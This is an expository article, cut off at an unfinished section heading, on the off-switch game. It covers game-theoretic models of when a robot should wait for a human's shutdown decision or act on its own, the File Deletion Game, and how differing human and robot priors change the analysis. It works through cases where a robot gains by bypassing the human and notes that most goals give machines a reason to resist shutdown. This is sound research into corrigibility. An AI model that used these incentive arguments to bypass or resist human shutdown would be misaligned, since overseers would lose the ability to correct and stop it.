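# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in shutdown games where the human and the robot hold different priors

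## The off-switch game and where prior beliefs enter it

The off-switch game is a game-theoretic model of a machine that a person can switch off, but that can also bypass the switch. The players are a human, H, and a robot, R. R is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or wait and let H decide. Researchers use the game to study the shutdown problem. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't achieve anything while it is off. The game lets researchers calculate when R does better by bypassing the switch and when it does better by waiting.

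R's best move depends on how likely it thinks the action is to do good and on what it expects H to do, which depends on what H believes. Most published results assume that both players start with the same prior probabilities. The usual method is to look for the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff. If the players have different priors, they may calculate different averages, so this method can give a different answer for each player. Game theorists can instead use perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) in such cases. Roughly, in a PBE each player does the best it can at every point of the game given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs on the evidence according to the laws of probability.

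### States, priors and payoffs

A state is a complete description of the facts that matter to the outcome. Suppose a robot has a script to run on somebody's computer, and the only fact that matters is whether the script is sound or faulty, so there are two states. A prior is the set of probabilities that a player gives to the states before observing anything, for instance 0.8 for sound and 0.2 for faulty. Running a sound script is worth 10, running a faulty one is worth −30, and doing nothing is worth 0. Under this prior, the expected payoff of running the script, which is the average weighted by probability, is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, slightly better than doing nothing.

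Bayes' rule fixes how the probabilities should change with evidence. Suppose a test passes 90% of sound scripts and 30% of faulty ones, and this script passes. The new probability that the script is sound is the probability of "sound and passed" divided by the probability of "passed":

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.72}{0.78} \approx 0.92.$$

The expected payoff of running the script rises to about 6.9. A colleague who started at 0.4 instead of 0.8 and watched the same test would reach a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18) ≈ 0.67, which gives her an expected payoff of about −3.3. The two agree on the test's reliability and the value of every outcome, but one would run the script and the other would stop it.

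Off-switch games usually have a *common payoff*, meaning that H and R receive the same payoff in every outcome. This is a strong assumption about goals, since it makes R perfectly loyal to H, but it doesn't restrict what either believes, as the example of the colleague with the script shows.

### A human who knows what the action is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the model its original form. Write $U$ for the payoff of R's action. H knows $U$. R does not, and has only a probability distribution over its possible values. R moves first, and H gets a move only if R waits. (H's choices go by the names ON, which lets the action go ahead, and OFF, which stops it.)

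| R's move | Payoff if H would play OFF | Payoff if H would play ON |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational H plays ON when $U \ge 0$ and OFF when $U < 0$, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$. R cannot compute this payoff, but it can take the expectation under its own beliefs. For R, waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, acting at once is worth $E[U]$, and switching itself off is worth 0.

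The proof that waiting is never worse takes two lines. Whatever number $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Waiting gains R $E[\max(-U,0)]$ over acting at once, which is the average harm that H prevents, and $E[\max(U,0)]$ over switching off, which is the average good that switching off would forgo. R's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts. If R gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly the best move.

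*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a numerical example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a digital assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Suppose instead that Rob is much more confident that Alice will value the booking, and puts its worth between −10 and 90. Booking outright is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

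The proof uses only R's prior, which appears inside the expectation and can be any distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set R's initial belief equal to the distribution from which $U$ is drawn, but the proof doesn't need this assumption, because $\max(U,0) \ge U$ holds for each value of $U$. H's prior doesn't appear because she knows $U$, and her rule (play ON if $U \ge 0$) doesn't involve probabilities. Even if she thought R's prior was absurd, that would change neither what she does nor whether R should wait. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the model with an opening move by Nature that determines the payoff. They likewise take the theorem to mean that, with a rational H, waiting is at least as good for R as any other action, whatever R believes.

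So the original theorem needs no common prior. It does need H's answer to track $U$ perfectly, and R's prior starts to matter as soon as that fails. Neth lets Alice's answer come out wrong with probability ε, in either direction. For the confident Rob, asking is then worth

$$0.9(1-ε) \times 45 + 0.1ε \times (-5) = 40.5 - 41ε,$$

which drops below the 40 from booking outright once ε passes about 1.2%. The same sum for the unsure Rob gives 0.6(1−ε) × 30 + 0.4ε × (−20) = 18 − 26ε, and asking stays ahead of the 10 from booking until ε reaches about 31%. If one answer in fifty goes astray, then, the unsure Rob keeps asking and the confident Rob stops. Neth finds this awkward for the whole approach. Its attraction was that designers would not have to write down the right goal for the machine, and now they seem to need the right prior, which may be just as hard.

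Neth also separates learning information from choosing how to act on it, which the original proof treats as one. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided that the person who learns it updates by Bayes' rule and then makes the decision herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their result as an exact analogue, but in their game H makes the decision after R waits, and R cannot override a refusal. The analogy holds in the original game because H chooses exactly as R would if it learned the sign of $U$. The role of priors in the later games depends almost entirely on whether this is still true.

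### When each player sees only part of the state

H's perfect knowledge is the assumption that fits worst with the machines people worry about, which may well have read files, scanned sensors or run tests that no human has looked at. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. They call the robot an assistant and write A for it; the letter R serves here throughout. Their game has four ingredients:

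- a finite set of states;
- an *observation structure*, which gives for each state the joint probabilities of what H sees and what R sees;
- a prior over the states, $P_0$;
- two payoffs for each state $s$, namely $u_a(s)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(s)$ if it does not.

Chance draws a state $s$ from $P_0$, and H and R each receive a private observation. R then acts, waits, or switches itself off. If R waits, H plays ON or OFF. Both players then receive $u_a(s)$ if the action went ahead and $u_o(s)$ if it did not. Asking H carries no penalty, there is only one round, and the structure of the game is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

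A player who sees observation $o$ forms an *interim belief* by Bayes' rule, exactly as in the script example:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P_0(s)\,P(o \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P_0(s')\,P(o \mid s')}.$$

H and R usually have different interim beliefs because they have seen different things. But they apply the formula to the same $P_0$, so they would agree completely if they pooled their observations.

$P_0$ is the distribution from which chance draws the state, and it is also both H's prior and R's prior. Garber and colleagues make this explicit in an appendix, where they define the general class of games to which theirs belongs and have all players take $P_0$ as their prior. Their solution concept, an *optimal policy pair*, is a strategy for H and a strategy for R that together give the highest expected common payoff under $P_0$. Because the players share a prior and a payoff function, they face a joint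 optimisation problem with no conflict between them.

### The File Deletion Game

Their main example shows that a loyal R facing a rational H can still do better by acting without letting her decide. H wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. R has obtained and checked code for the job, so only R knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches her version deletes the files, and does so faster on 2.0. Modern code crashes a 1.0 machine, while legacy code on a 2.0 machine fails without much damage. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

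| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

H sees the row and R sees the column.

Suppose R always waits. On version 1.0, H faces +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she plays OFF. On version 2.0, she faces −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she plays ON. The code runs only in the two states of the bottom row, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

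Now let R run legacy code at once and wait only when the code is modern, while H plays as before. The code runs in three states, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole improvement comes from the top left cell, where the code works but H, unable to see its type, would have stopped it.

Garber and colleagues state that this is the only optimal pair and leave the short check to the reader. For each of H's four possible strategies, one can find R's best move in each column. Each figure in brackets is the sum of the payoffs from R's best move in that column, and dividing the total by four gives the expected payoff.

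| H plays ON | R's best move, legacy code | R's best move, modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | act or wait (+2) | any (0) | 1/2 |
| only on 1.0 | wait (+3) | act or switch off (0) | 3/4 |
| only on 2.0 | act (+2) | wait (+5) | 7/4 |
| never | act (+2) | any (0) | 1/2 |

Only one row reaches 7/4, and in that row R's best moves are unique.

All of these numbers depend on the even prior. H stops the code on version 1.0 because she gives legacy and modern code equal odds. If she had thought legacy code three times as likely as modern code, her average payoff if R always waited would have been 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and she would have let the code run. In the original game, H's choice could not shift in this way. R's choice also depends on its prior. When R sees legacy code, it acts because it gives the two versions equal odds, which makes acting worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1.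 An R that was 90% sure of version 2.0 would value acting at 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, and against the same H it would switch itself off.

Unlike in the original game, H can also learn from R's decision to wait. In the optimal pair, R waits only on modern code, so if H knows R's strategy, she can infer the kind of code when R waits. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. It does not change H's choices here, but in general her belief after R waits depends on her prior, her own observation and what she takes R's strategy to be. Which strategy pairs are equilibria is a separate question from which pair is optimal.

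### What R gives up by waiting, and what information adds

R's observations are *redundant* if someone who has seen H's observations would learn nothing more about the state from R's. Garber and colleagues prove that in this case there is an optimal pair in which R always waits. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, if H's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which R never waits. In both cases the better-informed player can make every decision, even without knowing the full state. This generalises the 2016 theorem, which assumed that H knew everything relevant to the decision.

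If R always waits, H can reproduce the results of any pair of strategies. R's observation depends on the state only through H's, so H can simulate it by drawing from its distribution given her own observation. She then works out whether the original pair would have let the action through, and plays ON if so and OFF if not. Each outcome has the same probability in every state as under the original pair, so R loses nothing by always waiting, provided that H plays well.

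The other result compares optimal payoffs under different observation structures. One structure is *more informative* than another if adding noise to its observations produces the other. The noise must act on each player's observation separately, though a shared coin toss may decide which kind of noise each player gets. Garber and colleagues apply a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to show that one structure gives at least as high an optimal payoff as another in every off-switch game if and only if it is more informative. The "if" direction again follows by imitation, because players with the more informative structure can add the noise themselves and play as they would under the other structure, so their best pair of strategies does at least as well.

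The result fails without the condition on the noise. Garber and colleagues take a state made of two digits, each 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. The action yields 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match, and stopping it yields 0. When H sees one digit and R sees the other, their best expected payoff is 3/4. If H instead learns only whether the digits differ, and R learns nothing, the expected payoff is 1, because R waits and H lets the action through only when the digits differ. The new observations are a function of the old ones and carry less information overall, but they give H information that was previously split between the two players, which noise acting on each player separately cannot do.

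Giving H more information can raise the optimal payoff while making R wait less often. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, all equally likely. One kind of code pays +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, the other pays −5, +3 and +3, and R sees which kind it has. If H can read only the first digit of her version number, the optimal pair has R wait every time, for a payoff of 1. If she can read the whole number, the optimal payoff rises to 4/3, and R runs the first kind of code without asking. The pair then runs the code in every case except the one that pays −5, which is possible only if R does not consult H about the first kind. However, Garber and colleagues show that giving H more information can lower the payoff if she ignores what R's waiting reveals about its observation.

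Both results hold for any prior, as long as H and R share it. Whether R's observations are redundant depends only on the observation structure and on which states are possible, so H and R would agree about it even with different priors over the same possible states. The imitation step doesn't depend on the prior either, because it matches results state by state. The common prior matters when H stops imitating and starts to optimise. She plays ON when her own interim belief favours it. If R has the same prior and its observations are redundant, R would have made the same choice had it seen what she saw, so it loses nothing by leaving the choice to her. Good's theorem requires this match between H's choice and R's. With different priors, H may weigh the same evidence differently from R, and we have to specify whose prior defines "optimal", so neither result carries over as it stands.

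### The case left open

Garber and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their list of future work, where they suggest studying other solution concepts for the partially observable game, such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium when H and R have different priors over the state. They also list irrational humans and players who reason only a few steps ahead. They do not develop the equilibrium idea, and an appendix explains that they did not need it because optimal pairs can be analyzed as if both players chose their strategies at the same moment, ignoring the order of moves. They add that the order could matter for studying play that is not optimal, and again mention perfect Bayesian equilibrium. When H and R hold different priors, the analysis has to include what H concludes when R waits, which a method that ignores the order of moves cannot do.

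Later models have added private information but kept the common prior. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have H send R a record of her preferences, from which R estimates what she values. They define perfect Bayesian equilibrium for their game, but they make the parameters of the prior common knowledge. In Tong's (2026) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, only H knows her preferences and only R knows whether its proposal is dangerous, but they share a common prior over both.

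In Tong's example, a small difference in the prior changes the operator's decision. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, which is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The common prior puts the chance of collapse at 0.30. An operator who does not treat the robot's request for a decision as a warning expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead. The expected value falls to zero at a collapse probability of about 0.34, so the same operator with a prior of 0.35 would stop the robot.

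## Deciding whether the human and the robot really have different priors

Suppose a warehouse robot puts the chance that a shelf will collapse at 0.30 and its operator puts it at 0.35. The robot may have scanned the shelf and noticed something the operator missed, or both may have the same information about the shelf but have started from different probabilities. A modeller has to choose between these explanations before writing down a game, because the operator should react to the robot's opinion only in the first case.

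### What H should learn from R's opinion

The script is again worth 10 if it is sound and −30 if it is faulty, and the test passes 90% of sound scripts and 30% of faulty ones. H and R both start with a probability of 0.6 that the script is sound, and only R runs the test. The script passes, so R's probability rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12) = 9/11, or about 0.82. H, still at 0.6, expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 from running the script and would stop it. If R then tells her that its probability is 0.82, she can work out that the script passed, and her probability should rise to 0.82 too. Her expected payoff becomes about 8.2 − 5.5 = 2.7, so she should let the script run.

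Now suppose R has run no test and reports 0.82 because its designers chose that number as its prior. The report gives H no information about the script, so she should stay at 0.6 and stop R. If she mistook this case for the one where R had run a test, she would allow an action with an average loss of 6 under her own prior.

The two sources of disagreement can also occur together. Suppose H starts at 0.6 and R at 0.8, and R privately runs the test, sees a pass and reports 12/13, about 0.92. R's odds (the probability of "sound" divided by the probability of "faulty") rose from 4 to 12, so the evidence tripled them. H should therefore triple her own odds, from 1.5 to 4.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82, rather than adopt R's number. She can do this only if she knows R's prior, because she needs it to work out how much R's odds changed.

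### The common-prior assumption and the agreement theorem

John Harsanyi laid the foundations for the theory of games with private information in three papers from 1967 and 1968. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, credits him with the argument that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so every difference of opinion comes from a difference in information. In a model, everyone starts with the same distribution over the states and updates it on their own information by Bayes' rule. Economists call this the common-prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine.

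Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, quotes a 1987 passage in which Aumann wrote that the vast majority of economic work on private information assumed a common prior, explicitly or implicitly. Aumann added that authors sometimes allowed for distinct priors in their definitions but usually returned to a common prior for the theorems and examples.

Aumann's theorem is the best-known consequence of the common prior assumption. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence. To prove this, let $C$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge between H and R. From H's side, $C$ consists of separate blocks, one for each observation she might have made. Her probability for the event $A$ is common knowledge, so it is the same number $q$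 in every block. The prior probability that $A$ and a given block both occur is therefore $q$ times the prior probability of the block. Adding up the blocks gives $P(A \mid C) = q$. The same sum from R's side gives $P(A \mid C) = r$, where $r$ is R's probability. Both sums use the same $P$, so $q = r$. If H and R have different priors, the last step fails, and they can disagree indefinitely even when both probabilities are common knowledge.

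Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. H and R each toss it once in private. If H sees heads and R sees tails, H's probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 and R's is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. The inference is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads and a tail also lead to 2/3, so a report of 2/3 may be based on one toss or four, and it isn't clear how far the listener should move. The theorem implies they would eventually reach the same number if they kept exchanging revised probabilities, but one exchange may not be enough.

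This makes the theorem a useful guide to what H should do with R's opinion, if the two share a prior. Aumann wrote that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense when they are in effect exchanging information, but not when the difference between their priors is "innate".

### The dispute over the assumption

The theorem can also be used as evidence against the doctrine, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. Aumann raised this objection but thought it inconclusive, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in handling evidence. In a 1998 reply to a critic, he defended common priors by arguing that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs.

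Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accepted that utilities differ from person to person but not that probabilities do. In Savage's theory of expected utility, which most economists use, the analyst derives both separately for each decision maker. The off-switch game with a common payoff reverses the usual practice by giving the human and the robot identical utilities and leaving open whether their probabilities differ.

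Faruk Gul, the critic to whom Aumann replied, doubted that the common prior assumption had a clear meaning. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) distinguished two readings of the standard model. On the first, the model describes only what people believe now about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. The other states are then a notational device, and since there was never a "prior stage", an assumption about that stage refers to nothing. On the second, the prior stage is real, but Gul considers this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and the common prior problematic within it. Hellman mentions a related objection, that people never all had the same information because they receive different sensory data from birth.

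Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, accept Gul's point about the prior stage but not his conclusion. They show that, for two people, the assumption is equivalent to there being no aspect of their present beliefs on which they agree to disagree. An aspect can be the probability of an event or, for example, the expected value of any quantity that depends on the state. (The exact equivalence is with a weak version of the assumption, which lets the common prior give probability zero to the actual state.) This answers the charge that the assumption is meaningless, but it gives no reason to think that real people's beliefs satisfy it.

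Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers such a reason. It comes from the way people get their priors. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he imagines learning that somebody put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random. You would probably want to reverse the change, so some origins seem to discredit a prior. To make this precise, Hanson gives each agent $i$ a "pre-prior" $q_i$, which is a distribution over combinations of a state and an assignment of priors $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the agents. His condition, *pre-rationality*, is that

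$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

for every event $E$. In words, if the agent treats the news of who received which prior as evidence, it should arrive at the prior that it actually has.

Suppose H thinks $E$ would have been just as likely if she and R had received each other's priors. Under the condition, her probability for $E$ given the actual assignment equals the value in her own prior, and her probability given the swapped assignment equals the value in R's. Since she thinks these probabilities are equal, the two priors agree about $E$. Hanson applies this to two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is finite. They cannot attribute their disagreement to genes for optimism and pessimism, because the rules of inheritance apply equally to both and have nothing to do with the size of the universe. To keep his prior, each must believe that the process that produced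 it tracked the truth better than the process that produced the other's.

### Which arguments apply to a person and a machine

Gul's objection loses some of its force for a programmed robot. If an engineer programs a distribution into R before switching on its sensors, R has a real prior stage, and anyone can look up what its prior was. H has no such record, and her "prior" is whatever she believed at the point the modeller chose as the start of the game.

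Aumann's defence is about what rationality requires, but an engineer can fail to meet that requirement by building two robots with the same sensors and different priors. The defence would help her choose a prior only if there were a known right prior for each body of information, and Neth's worry about the confident Rob was that designers may not know it. Morris's question still applies unchanged.

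Hanson's argument depends on symmetry in how the agents got their priors. Two siblings got their temperaments from the same random process, but H and R got their beliefs in very different ways. If H knows that a programmer entered 0.82 as a rough guess, she can consistently believe that her own prior is better connected to the facts about scripts. Hanson allows this kind of origin dispute, so pre-rationality doesn't require her to share R's prior.

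R's position is harder to defend. Abram Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, discusses an example by Wei Dai in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will give coin flips a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 of landing heads. Suppose the robot knows this and believes the programmer's flip is independent of all others. Then the chance of heads on a later flip should be the same whichever prior the robot received, yet pre-rationality requires 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other. The robot breaks no law of probability, but it cannot be pre-rational. Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot's position. He also considers Wei Dai's complaint that the condition gives the robot no guidance on what to believe instead. This matters in a shutdown game because a robot may keep acting on a prior it has no good reason to trust.

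With a trained machine it is less clear what counts as a prior. Its opinions on the day it meets H come partly from training data, most of which H has never seen. A modeller who starts the clock before training will treat the data as R's private observation, and H should then learn from R's opinions. A modeller who starts it at deployment will treat the same opinions as R's prior, and H will ignore them. The second model gives H bad advice if the data were informative. It helps to ask whether H would come round to R's view if she could examine everything R had learned from. To the extent that she would, the disagreement comes from private evidence, and whatever remains is a difference in priors. (Many economists assume that enough shared experience would remove the remainder as well, a claim that Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*,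 investigate.)

### A test for two observations each

Once the modeller has written down what each player would believe after each observation, they can check by arithmetic whether a common prior fits. The example here uses the observations from the File Deletion Game, where H sees version 1.0 or 2.0 and R sees legacy code (L) or modern code (M). In this example, both players consider all four combinations possible. The state may include other facts, such as whether the files have a backup.

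A common prior that gives positive probability to every state exists if and only if two conditions hold.

The first condition is that, for each combination of version and code, H and R must give the same probabilities to the facts neither observes. Suppose that, given version 1.0 and legacy code, H thinks a backup exists with probability 0.9 and R thinks so with probability 0.5. They would still disagree after pooling their observations, so private evidence cannot explain their disagreement. If neither player observes anything, this is the only condition, and it requires the two priors to be identical.

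The second condition concerns what each believes about the other's observation. Let H's probability for L be $a$ if she sees 1.0 and $b$ if she sees 2.0. Let R's probability for 1.0 be $c$ if it sees L and $d$ if it sees M. If both sets of beliefs come from a common prior with probabilities $p_{1L}, p_{1M}, p_{2L}, p_{2M}$, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{p_{1L}}{p_{1M}}, \quad \frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{p_{2L}}{p_{2M}}, \quad \frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{p_{1L}}{p_{2L}}, \quad \frac{d}{1-d} = \frac{p_{1M}}{p_{2M}}.$$

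Dividing the first equation by the second, and the third by the fourth, produces the same fraction both times:

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b} \;=\; \frac{p_{1L}\,p_{2M}}{p_{1M}\,p_{2L}} \;=\; \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

This fraction is an odds ratio. It measures how strongly legacy code is associated with version 1.0, and it equals 1 if the two are unrelated. H and R have different information, but under a common prior their beliefs must imply the same odds ratio.

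Matching odds ratios are also sufficient, because we can use them to build a common prior. We give 1L a weight of 1. H's belief on version 1.0 then fixes the weight of 1M at $(1-a)/a$, and R's belief on legacy code fixes the weight of 2L at $(1-c)/c$. We can calculate the weight of 2M in two ways. The weight of 2L and H's belief on version 2.0 give $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}$, and the weight of 1M and R's belief on modern code give $\frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{1-d}{d}$. These are equal exactly when the odds ratios match. Dividing all four weights by their sum then gives the common prior, which is unique.

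The test fails when $a = 0.8$ and $b = c = d = 0.5$, because H's odds ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.5/0.5) = 4 and R's is 1. The weights of 1L, 1M and 2L are 1, 1/4 and 1, but 2M would need a weight of 1 to match H's beliefs and 1/4 to match R's. H thinks version 1.0 and legacy code tend to occur together, while R thinks they are unrelated. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ stay the same, the test passes only if $d = 0.2$.

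### Different priors that pass the test

H and R can start from very different priors and still pass:

| | H's prior | R's prior | Even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1.0, modern | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2.0, legacy | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2.0, modern | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

H gives version 1.0 a probability of 0.9 and legacy code 0.5, while R gives them 0.5 and 0.8. But H's 0.9 no longer matters once she sees the version, and on either version she gives legacy code a probability of 0.45/0.90 = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. R sees the code and, whichever code it sees, gives version 1.0 a probability of 0.40/0.80 = 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. So $a = b = c = d = 0.5$, both odds ratios are 1, and the even prior in the last column produces the same interim beliefs.

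The players make every decision after their observations, so they will behave as if they shared the even prior. Their real priors would matter only if one of them had to estimate the expected payoff or commit to a strategy before observing anything. In general, each player's prior can assign any nonzero probabilities to that player's own observations without affecting play. A modeller who finds two different priors should therefore run the test before giving up methods that rely on a common prior.

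### Larger games

With more observations, the test has to hold for every closed loop of states linked alternately by H's and R's beliefs. Hellman and Dov Samet prove the general version in a paper included in Hellman's *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (2012), and trace the idea to Harsanyi and to a 2009 paper by Rodrigues-Neto. If H has $m$ possible observations, R has $n$, and all combinations are possible, checks on the $(m-1)(n-1)$ two-by-two blocks that include both H's and R's first observations are enough. For example, if H and R each have three possible observations, four checks are enough.

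Hellman and Samet also show that when both players have at least two observations and every combination can occur, the beliefs that fit a common prior form a *nowhere dense* set. This means that arbitrarily close to any beliefs that pass the test there are others that fail, and small enough changes to those others will not make them pass. With two observations each, for example, only one value of $d$ passes once $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed. Numbers obtained by asking people, or by estimating a machine's beliefs, will therefore nearly always fail by some small amount. A small mismatch may be rounding error, so its size matters.

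If one player has only one possible observation, $(m-1)(n-1)$ is zero and there is nothing to check. In the original off-switch game, for example, R observes nothing, so any prior it holds can serve as the common prior.

### Bets and repeated estimates

Morris, Samet and Feinberg independently found a different description of the same property, as Hellman recounts. A common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that both players would expect to win whatever they had observed. The failing example above must therefore allow such a bet. Here is one, with the amounts that R would pay to H (a minus sign means that H pays R):

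| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +2 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −3 | +4 |

On version 1.0, H expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, and on version 2.0 she expects 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 4 = 0.5. R expects 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 on legacy code and 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 on modern code. Both expect to gain from the bet in every state, although it is zero-sum. In a game with a common payoff, neither would care about a transfer between them, so the bet only serves to reveal their beliefs.

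Gul's example is less clear-cut. The odds ratios are 2/3 and 1, and Bonanno and Nehring found a quantity that one person always expects to be 0.11 and the other always expects to be 0.12. The two people's probabilities are not common knowledge for any uncertain event, so Aumann's theorem alone would not have shown that they lack a common prior.

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, found a further criterion that uses estimates of estimates. Ask H for the expected value of some quantity, ask R what it expects her answer to be, ask H what she expects R's answer to that to be, and continue. Then do the same starting with R. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, both sequences settle on the same number. (This assumes that no smaller set of states is common knowledge.)

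In the failing example, let the quantity be 1 if the code matches the version and 0 otherwise. If H goes first, she answers 0.8 on version 1.0 and 0.5 on version 2.0. R gives the two versions equal odds whatever code it sees, so it expects her answer to be 0.65, and all later answers are 0.65 too. If R goes first, it answers 0.5 on either kind of code, and all later answers are 0.5. Hellman measures how far apart the priors are with respect to that quantity by the gap between the two limits, here 0.15. The gap also limits open disagreement. If it is common knowledge that H's estimate is at least as high as R's, it cannot also be common knowledge that hers is higher by more than 0.15. In the example, her estimate is 0.3 higher than R's on version 1.0 and equal to it on version 2.0.

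### Why no finite set of questions can settle it

All of these tests start from a complete model, so an investigator who can only question H and R is in a weaker position. Even a disagreement that both players know about doesn't prove that their priors differ, as Aumann showed with an example. Two people share a prior that gives four states, 1 to 4, equal probability. The first can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. In state 1, the first gives the event {1, 4} probability 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply because these probabilities aren't common knowledge. The second person can't rule out state 3, in which the first wouldn't know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

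Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that questions about finitely many levels of belief cannot settle whether players who agree on which states are possible have different priors. Level one is what each player believes about the world, level two is what each believes about the other's level-one beliefs, and so on. For any finite model in which such players have different priors, and any number of levels $N$, there is another finite model with a common prior and a state in which all beliefs up to level $N$ are the same as in the original.

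His construction is easy to follow in a small case. Suppose that H thinks a script is sound with probability 2/3, R thinks so with probability 1/3, neither has any evidence, and all this is common knowledge. No common prior fits. Now imagine eight equally likely states, of which S1 to S4 are copies of "sound" and F1 to F4 are copies of "faulty". Each player can tell only which of its own groups the state is in:

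| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | S1, S2, F1 | S3, S4, F2 | F3, F4 |
| R | S1, F1, F2 | S2, F3, F4 | S3, S4 |

Let the true state be S1. H is in her first group, where two of the three states are sound, so her probability is 2/3. R is in its first group, and its probability is 1/3. H thinks R may be in its first or second group, but R's probability is 1/3 in both, so she is certain that it is 1/3. By the same reasoning, R is certain that hers is 2/3. The first two levels are the same as in the original story, but here both players have the even prior over the eight states, and their disagreement comes entirely from private information.

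The difference appears at level three, because H cannot rule out S2. In S2, R would give probability 2/3 to being in F3 or F4, where H would be certain that the script was faulty. So H is no longer sure that R knows her probability. Each doubling of the number of copies moves the difference up one level, so repeated doubling can move it as high as we like but never removes it.

Finitely many levels of belief can reveal different priors only when H and R disagree about what is possible. For example, if H is certain that the script is faulty and also certain that R gives "faulty" a probability of zero, no common prior can produce her beliefs. In other cases, questioning cannot detect different priors. The odds-ratio test can, but only because it assumes that the whole table of interim beliefs is common knowledge, which fixes infinitely many levels at once.

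A modeller therefore has to justify different priors in some other way, such as by the record of how R got its prior and what it has observed since. The choice can still change the model's predictions. In Lipman's version of the story, the players value an asset. With different priors, it is common knowledge that both would gain from a trade. In the model with a common prior, they know this, know that they know it, and so on up to level $N$, but it is never common knowledge.

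## Setting up and solving a game in which only the priors differ

A modeller who has decided that H and R start from different probabilities needs to change only the prior in the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues. The two-prior game replaces the shared prior $P_0$ with $P_H$ for H and $P_R$ for R, and keeps the same states, observation structure, order of moves and common payoffs $u_a(s)$ and $u_o(s)$.

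### The two-prior game

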